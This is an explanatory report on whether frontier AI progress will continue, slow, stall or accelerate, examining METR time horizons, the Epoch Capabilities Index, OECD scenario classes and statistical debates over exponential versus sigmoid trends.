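# Whether AI progress will continue, slow or stall, and how states plan without knowing

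## What would it mean for AI progress to continue, slow, stall or accelerate?

Discussion of AI progress usually centres on the capability of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their capability could keep rising at its recent pace, rise more slowly, stop rising for some years, or rise faster than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats all four possibilities as plausible between now and 2030. It finds that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and that there is little agreement among experts about which possibility is most likely.

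Governments care about the pace of AI progress because power stations, school curricula and weapons programmes take years to plan, and a plan that suits a plateau may work badly if progress accelerates. They also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for proof may leave a country exposed to serious harm.

### How developers make a frontier model

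A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) arranged in layers that data pass through. It learns its skills in training instead of having them programmed by hand. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, developers feed the network huge amounts of text and other data and have it predict what comes next. Given the words "the kettle began to", it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. After trillions of these adjustments, the network has learned grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict. A pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers call the amount of calculation "compute".

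A freshly pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further, in large part by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from people who compare two answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Automatic checks are cheap and can be run at great scale, so Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, expect the fastest progress in subjects like mathematics, where a machine can verify the answer. Their study is a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies.

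Finally, inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it answers or acts. The American company OpenAI began to increase this deliberately with its o1 models in 2024. Before replying, such a model writes out intermediate steps, checks them and abandons approaches that fail, and it solves harder problems when it takes more steps. Developers can also turn a model into an AI agent by connecting it to a web browser, a file store or a program that runs code, and letting it pursue a goal over many steps.

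Improvement can therefore come from several sources. If larger pretraining runs stopped improving models, that alone would not be a stall. Bengio and colleagues report that the gains of 2025 came increasingly from training after pretraining and from inference compute.

### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of PhD-level science questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Such scores are easy to compare, but when models level off near 100%, the test has no hard questions left for them, and they may still be improving. Test questions also leak into training data, so a model may have memorised the answers. Most benchmarks consist of short, clearly stated tasks with checkable solutions, whereas much paid work is long, vague and hard to mark. Bengio and colleagues describe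 an "evaluation gap" between test results and practical use. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

The time horizon is an attempt to express capability in a more natural unit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gathers tasks of very different lengths and records how long skilled people need for each. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and the model may well finish in minutes.

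The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. For the best systems of 2025, Bengio and colleagues give a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, and many professional settings would demand more than 80%. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. In METR's 2025 data, which Hobbs and colleagues tabulate, it ranged from under two minutes for operating a computer through its screen to about twelve hours for written science questions. People who quote "the" time horizon normally mean the one for software tasks, where the data are best. Even those tasks leave out much of what makes a programmer's job difficult, such as incomplete information, scarce resources and coordination with others.

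Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines each model's results from many benchmarks into a single score. Readers can use it to compare models tested on different benchmarks, including an old model and a new one for which the old benchmarks have become too easy. But a ten-point gain does not correspond to any known amount of work, and the index does not measure skills that its benchmarks leave out.

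### When is a trend steady?

Whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Suppose a model's time horizon is one hour today. In the table below, it either doubles every four months or grows by a fixed seven hours a year.

| Time from now | Doubling every four months | Adding seven hours a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 year | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 years | 64 hours | 15 hours |
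| 3 years | 512 hours | 22 hours |

After one year, the fixed addition and the doubling can't be told apart by their totals. After three, the totals differ by a factor of more than twenty, though both have grown regularly. On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the fixed addition is a straight line and the doubling is a curve that steepens. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 256 to 512. The doubling is then a straight line, and the fixed addition flattens as if its growth were slowing.

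Two people can therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether progress is slowing without either being wrong. Time horizons are usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, where "steady" progress means a constant doubling time. That standard is demanding, since a trend can fall well short of it and still add far more hours each year than the year before. Small differences in doubling time also compound. If time horizons doubled every seven months instead of every four, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours after three years, rather than 512. For the ECI, people usually quote points per year, which treats steady progress as a straight line on an ordinary axis. A straight stretch on either chart doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, since a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that ends at a ceiling) also begins with near-constant doubling.

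### The OECD's four scenario classes

Hobbs and colleagues provide the most widely used vocabulary for the paths AI progress might take. They reviewed the research literature, interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, presented drafts to an OECD expert group, and extended past trends in time horizons to mid-2030 as a supplementary check. They used this evidence, which runs to October 2025, to build four classes of scenario.

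In the first, *progress stalls*. The best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, with more convenient products built around them. They quickly do a range of tasks that would take a person hours, but they still make things up, and people have to write detailed instructions, supply the context and review the output. The paper compares this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

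In *progress slows*, systems keep improving by increments, whereas in a stall even incremental gains largely cease. The two are easy to confuse because people often call any disappointment a "plateau". By 2030, systems are markedly better than those of 2025. They handle well-defined tasks that would take a person hours or days, reason at a researcher's level in structured parts of mathematics and science, and run errands on a computer, while people define the tasks and review important decisions. The historical parallel is antibiotics, where discoveries became rarer once existing methods had yielded their easy finds.

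*Progress continues* means that AI improves as much by 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. AI systems carry out many entirely digital professional tasks that would take a person about a month. People set the direction and limits, and the systems work largely on their own within them. The systems approximate learning on the job through large stores of notes and frequent retraining. They remain weaker in the physical world and in complicated social situations.

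In the *progress accelerates* scenario, AI systems match or surpass people in most or all cognitive tasks by 2030. They pursue broad goals, revise them when circumstances change, and learn continually. Robots do complex work in many industries, but they mostly still lag behind people unless they were built for the specific job. In one variant, AI reaches superintelligence, meaning it far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

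The extrapolations give numbers for the four classes. Each entry in the last three columns is a 50% time horizon for mid-2030, except the driving entries, which are how long a car drives before a person has to intervene.

| Class | Assumed doubling time | Software engineering | Using websites | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
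| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Continues | Unchanged | 24 days | 14 days | 1 day |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over 1 month | Over 1 month | 1 day |

The figures count days of 24 hours, so 24 days of software work is 576 hours, or more than fourteen 40-hour working weeks. That is much more than the month of work in the paper's own description of the same class. The rates of change are illustrative, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. If each doubling came 30% faster, their accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034.

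The level at which the first class stalls is also out of date. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) has since put one model's time horizon at 16 hours or more on software tasks, compared with four hours in the table. Progress could still stall, but a stall beginning now would start from a higher level than the paper describes for that class. The paper also allows for progress to remain rapid until 2027 and then flatten.

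Hobbs and colleagues claim that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four classes. This is much weaker than saying that all four are equally likely, and they assign no probabilities. The specialists they interviewed mostly expected performance in line with the two middle classes, but had little confidence in their predictions and considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The four scenarios reached a larger audience through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses them in its chapter on capabilities by 2030 to illustrate the range of possible outcomes. The OECD describes its paper as a contribution to that report. Agreement between the two documents should not count as independent confirmation, because seven of the nine people interviewed for the OECD paper also worked on the safety report, Yoshua Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers.

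### Capability and diffusion

All four classes concern what the best systems can do. Diffusion, the spread of existing AI into firms, government and armed forces, is separate and can move at a different speed. In the stalled scenario of Hobbs and colleagues, adoption continues and companies keep building applications, much as air travel kept growing long after airliners stopped getting faster. A country in such a world could see large effects on jobs, crime or warfare simply because more people were using existing systems. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes two futures in which capability progress slows equally, one with limited adoption and less disruption than expected, the other with wide adoption and considerable displacement of workers.

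Capability might also advance quickly while hospitals, courts and companies hesitate to use it, for reasons of reliability, law, cost or habit. Adoption also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably fewer than a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Models may therefore still be improving when companies report little benefit from AI in a survey, and a new benchmark record is poor evidence that an economy is about to change.

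Adoption and progress at the frontier affect each other, mainly through money. Training runs depend on investors who expect a return, and that return depends on customers who find the systems worth paying for. If adoption disappoints for long enough, investment may fall and frontier progress may slow or stop, even without a technical limit.

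## How steady has progress been so far?

Frontier models have improved steadily on test tasks since 2019, and faster since about 2024. Neither of the two main measures had flattened by late November 2026. Researchers know much less about how fast AI has improved at ordinary work, because AI companies released their first detailed data on it only in September 2026.

### How METR builds its series

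METR publishes its latest time horizons, and explains how it estimates them, on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a program that scores the result. To estimate how long a task takes humans, METR uses the geometric mean of the times from professionals' successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

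METR runs each AI model six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a curve for each model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

In this equation, t is the time a person needs for a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is the t at which β log₂(t) equals α. The curve averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first suite. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

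METR does not use release dates in this calculation, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. The table gives the estimates that *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reported in April 2026, along with the estimate for the model METR added in May. OpenAI made the GPT models and o1, and its American rival Anthropic makes Claude.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
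| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The later figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure is 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. At 5.3 hours it doubled every 4.7 months, and at 66 hours every 2.1 months. Even the slowest of these is faster than the seven-month pace METR first reported, although the estimate for o1 is uncertain too. Lee is more doubtful about the two-month doubling from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, which he thinks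 could be a statistical artefact.

### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks that the model usually fails and tasks that it usually completes. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) counted only about 230 tasks in its suite, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. A model with a true horizon of 40 hours would complete most of them, so its score would depend on a handful of long tasks. Cotra adds that the human completion times are more often guesses for the long tasks. METR had already called the suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

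When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The model's figure is therefore a lower bound, and nobody can tell from it whether the model was on the trend or well above it.

In March, METR had also corrected an error in its regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that restrains extreme slopes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. With a doubling time of three months, a 20% reduction equals about one month of progress, much less than the uncertainty in the estimates. In its March note on the correction, METR identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

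METR has since extended the suite. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents results on publicly available AI models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If task length doubled every four months from twelve hours in February, it would reach about 40 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the reported result is roughly on trend. But the figure is second-hand and has no confidence interval.

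Progress in 2026 quickly overtook Cotra's careful forecast. In January she expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

### Which doubling time?

People quote very different doubling times for METR's series, mainly because they fit different stretches of it.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
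| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025, first suite | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2019 to January 2026, larger suite | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to January 2026, larger suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to January 2026, larger suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| Update of November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The first row comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which already raised the possibility that progress had sped up since 2024. The next three come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons in January using a larger set of tasks. The last row comes from Faisal.

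The 89-day figure deserves the most caution. On the old tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, which means growth of about ten times a year instead of 17. The difference greatly affects extrapolations to 2030 but has little bearing on whether progress sped up. The 89-day estimate also predates the March correction, which lowered the most recent points. A doubling time of about four months is a safer summary of the pace since 2024. The trend has so far held up under statistical re-analysis. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, individual horizons shifted considerably but doubling times changed by less than 10%.

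According to the online essay *METR Time Horizons*, the faster pace will probably fade in 2026 or 2027. The figure reported for November does not show this yet.

### The Epoch index, and whether 2026 is on trend

The ECI shows a similar change of pace. Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the highest score to date rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In Epoch's tables, the top score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year.

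OpenAI's own version of the index has risen at nearly the same rate as Epoch's. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 for Epoch's. By this measure, progress in 2026 is on the faster trend or slightly above it.

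The two series are also consistent with each other. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year would mean a doubling every four months. Their consistency is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both measures depend heavily on tasks that a machine can score.

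Progress may have accelerated further at Anthropic. METR sent four researchers there for 11 weeks, and in November it reported that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check much of this.

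Anthropic's acceleration does not necessarily mean that the whole frontier sped up. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders without moving the frontier. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. He considers that reading untenable once the company's unreleased models are included, but outsiders have the least information about those models.

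### Two stalls that did not arrive

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been a leading advocate of larger training runs, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many commentators took this to mean that AI progress as a whole was stalling.

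Sutskever may well have been right about pretraining, but developers were already getting gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. It also reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% during the year.

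The next alarm followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but found a modest improvement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field's methods, called the model overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this.

METR's results were less dramatic than the reviews. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gave GPT-5's score as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April. That increase is close to what the old seven-month doubling time would produce, so GPT-5 was in line with the long-run trend but slower than the 2024 pace.

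Someone in the same thread pointed out that GPT-5's 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes. He called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of explosive progress that projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. He did not see how any model could reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The scenario's curve was therefore somewhat too steep, but the horizon had still grown nearly tenfold in well under a year.

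On both occasions people noticed a real problem, either a weak return on one training method or a disappointing product, and wrongly concluded that the whole field was stalling. Their mistakes are only weak evidence that the next alarm will also be false, because a real stall could look much the same in its first months.

### AI at work inside OpenAI and Google

The best evidence against a smooth trend comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports the company's first measurements of how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. OpenAI also cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those numbers.

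The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has a longer series, running from March to October. Over that period, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work: agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI warned that its employees may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. That could distort the trend in either direction, since people may give harder work to a better agent or learn to pick the jobs it does well.

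Naam argues that these data discredit the famous charts. He had already argued in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), that measured progress showed no runaway acceleration. He estimated there that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In November he put the 80% horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time in real use, at about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google published a similar chart for a single period, and the OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

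His conclusion depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Suppose one curve of METR's kind passes through OpenAI's two success rates for March and another through those for October, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks. The 50% time horizon then rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The same data can support both a fast trend and a slow one because agents completed many more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This calculation is rough, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the tasks used to estimate them.

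Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's September essay, said he was agnostic about it. He thought the argument rested on many assumptions, and that AI was improving so fast that the dispute over an explosion might matter little in practice.

METR's account of its method also answers part of the November critique, because METR never claimed that its horizons apply to experienced staff. The human times on its tasks are closer to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Applying the full tenfold difference would reduce his gaps to between threefold and fourfold. METR also measures the most capable models it can test under its own set-up, whereas company averages mix many users and tasks.

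A constant gap would also matter less than its size suggests. If the measures for test tasks and real work both doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would put real work about 20 months behind. If real work improves more slowly, as Naam maintains, the gap will keep widening, and the charts will become a poor guide to when AI could take over a researcher's job. OpenAI's data cover too short a period to show whether the gap is constant or widening.

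### Why test results can outrun real work

A test task has to be self-contained, so that a newcomer or an AI model can start from the instructions alone, but much real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a large body of existing code. An experienced engineer gets more done in two hours than a newcomer, so a two-hour task in a company's records is usually harder than a two-hour task in METR's suite.

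Scoring adds to the difference, since code can pass its automatic tests and still solve the wrong problem or be hard to read. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Lee points out that goals at work may change halfway through a task, and that people can disagree about whether a finished job is any good.

Training then widens the gap. Reinforcement learning relies largely on automatic checks, so models practise most on the sort of work that benchmarks contain. Suppose a job has a checkable part and a part that needs judgement, and a model must get both right. If its success rate rises from 50% to 95% on the checkable part but stays at 50% on the other, a benchmark of checkable tasks shows near mastery. Its success rate on the whole job rises only from 25% to about 48%, and further gains on the checkable part can raise it to 50% at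 most.

METR's November update gives some direct evidence that models' judgement is weak. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. The results cover only one point in time, so they don't show how quickly judgement is improving.

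Judgement can't be the whole explanation either. Agents at OpenAI did worst at writing code for the systems that run its models, even though programming is the field where benchmarks show the greatest strength. Lack of context may account for some of that. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also mentions assignments that seemed finished but contained errors that took people substantial work to correct.

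METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, although the time horizons themselves differed widely. This is a reason to expect AI's performance on real work to improve along with its test scores, perhaps after a delay. But most of these results also came from benchmarks, and some relied on weaker data than the software results.

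## Could the data show a plateau before it arrives?

METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index have both kept rising, but a curve that will soon level off can look almost like an exponential until it is about halfway to its ceiling. Past results therefore can't show whether progress will plateau in the next year or two. The best-known attempt to find a plateau in METR's data put the ceiling at a level that new models soon passed.

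### Why a ceiling stays hidden

The standard sigmoid is the logistic curve. For a time horizon h at time t, it is

h = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while h is still tiny. The date t₀ is the inflection point, when h reaches half of K. Until then the horizon gains more hours each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains fewer. The horizon's growth rate is r(1 − h/K). *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gets the same rule by starting with exponential growth and subtracting a quadratic term divided by a large number. When h is 1% of K, the growth rate is only 1% below r, a difference too small to notice.

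At first the logistic curve follows the pure exponential K exp(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the curve by this exponential gives 1 − h/K, so the fraction by which the curve falls short of the exponential always equals h/K, the share of the ceiling already reached. The table shows this shortfall for a horizon that initially doubles every four months. The last column gives the doubling time implied by the growth rate at each point.

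| Share of ceiling reached | Months since 10% | Shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 6 | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 13 | 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 19 | 75% | 16 months |
| 90% | 25 | 90% | 40 months |

When the time horizon reaches half its ceiling, it is half of what the exponential predicts. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, much wider than a factor of two, so a single model could fall this far short without anyone being able to tell. At 75% of the ceiling, the horizon is a quarter of what the exponential predicts. That gap is easier to detect, but growth has by then dropped to a quarter of its original rate. METR (2026) cautioned in a January note on the limits of its method that many people overstate the precision of time horizons.

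Several models together are more informative than one. If METR's suite contains unusually easy tasks, they raise every model's horizon, and much of this shared error cancels when models are compared. For this reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* treats the slope of the trend as more reliable than any single horizon. A lengthening doubling time could therefore become visible before the shortfall does. But only a few models a year set a new record, and the newest horizons are the least certain.

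The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate. While h is small, the curve is approximately K exp(−rt₀) × exp(rt), so from early data we can estimate the growth rate r and the product K exp(−rt₀), but not the ceiling K and the inflection point t₀ separately. With a four-month doubling time, raising the ceiling tenfold and moving the inflection point 13 months later would leave the early results almost unchanged.

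Epidemiologists face this problem with much better data, often daily case counts. For the Zika outbreak in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that estimates of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* reconstructed the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, whose last turning point came on 24 May. Data up to 25 May gave an estimated ceiling of 223 cases, with a range of 200 to 247. By 6 June the estimate was 249, just above that range. Each turning point became detectable only five to ten days after it happened.

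### A plateau at about four hours

In its original study, METR considered a sigmoid and placed the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

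They also built a model with two parts. Base ability comes from pretraining and from later training that does not teach reasoning. Reasoning ability comes from the training that OpenAI introduced with o1. The two multiply:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much base ability and reasoning ability contribute, and each ability follows its own logistic curve over time. For a model without reasoning training, the reasoning term is zero. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning ability was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026. Reasoning thus became the main source of growth just as base ability began to level off. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless there is another breakthrough.

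Ge and colleagues compared these curves with METR's exponential and with versions of the two-part model that used exponentials or splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces). The middle column gives the average squared difference between each curve and METR's horizons. The last column gives the square root of that figure in minutes, assuming the horizons were measured in minutes, which seems likely given the size of the numbers.

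| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this comparison. They tested every curve on the same data used to fit it, and their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's line. They also fitted the curves by different criteria, which they say makes the comparison unfair. They had no independent evidence that base and reasoning ability multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say their purpose was to show that forecasts of it are fragile. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has the same modest aim, although its title, *Position: AI Capabilities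 Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the original's question with a claim.

Measuring fit by squared error in the horizon itself gives far more weight to models with long horizons. A 20% error on GPT-2's two-second horizon is 0.4 seconds, while a 20% error on GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is 27 minutes. After squaring, the second error counts about 17 million times as much as the first. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so equal percentage errors count equally. The sigmoid's low error mainly shows that it passes close to a handful of recent models. It was also the only curve in the table fitted to minimise the error used to rank them.

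New models provide a better test. Ge and colleagues chart the fitted ceiling without giving its value, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025. The best horizon then was between the 92 minutes of OpenAI's o3, released in April, and the 137 minutes of GPT-5, released in August, so the ceiling must be roughly three to four and a half hours. On METR's larger task suite, GPT-5's horizon is about three hours, and the ceiling would be about four to six hours.

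GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had already reached about six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, though the low end of its interval is still compatible with the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview's result of 16 hours or more is incompatible with the ceiling.

The two-part model also underestimated progress. Its forecast stayed near an exponential that doubled about every seven months until July 2026, which would take GPT-5's three hours to nearly nine by then. METR's original exponential was also too low. These results rule out the ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted, but not a higher ceiling with a later inflection point.

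*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Astral Codex Ten's reply to the paper, puts it at the top of a list of sigmoids announced too early. The list also includes the repeated official forecasts that solar power installation was about to level off. The post accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but points out that this gives no reason to expect the end just when someone analyses the data.

### Four curves that fit equally well

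In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) avoided the weighting problem by estimating each AI model's ability from its successes and failures on METR's tasks, much as an exam board estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. On his scale, a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. He then tried four shapes for ability over time, which fitted the results about equally well, but their forecasts for a one-month horizon at 50% success differ greatly.

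| Ability over time | Average forecast | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | None given |

Each interval in the table is calculated as if the chosen curve were correct, so a narrow interval doesn't mean the forecast is reliable. Moss thinks the forecasts depend mostly on what the forecaster believed beforehand. He also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. METR's data hardly changed his starting estimate of that date, so they are as poor a guide to an explosion as to a plateau.

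The power law in Moss's analysis could have grown more slowly or more quickly than an exponential, and the data favoured faster growth. In reply, a METR researcher expected a constant doubling time, or something slightly faster, to fit best over the whole period since 2019. When Moss added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none closely fitted a visible kink in the trend before the newer models.

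### Equal multiples are not equal gains

Even a visible bend in METR's chart could mislead, because the chart measures ability in hours of human work. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate a flexible function that converts human time into difficulty for AI. This function replaces log₂(t) in METR's equation.

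The function is close to a straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 25-minute task in METR's suite is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Within this range, a slightly better model can therefore have a much longer time horizon. Going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's logarithmic chart.

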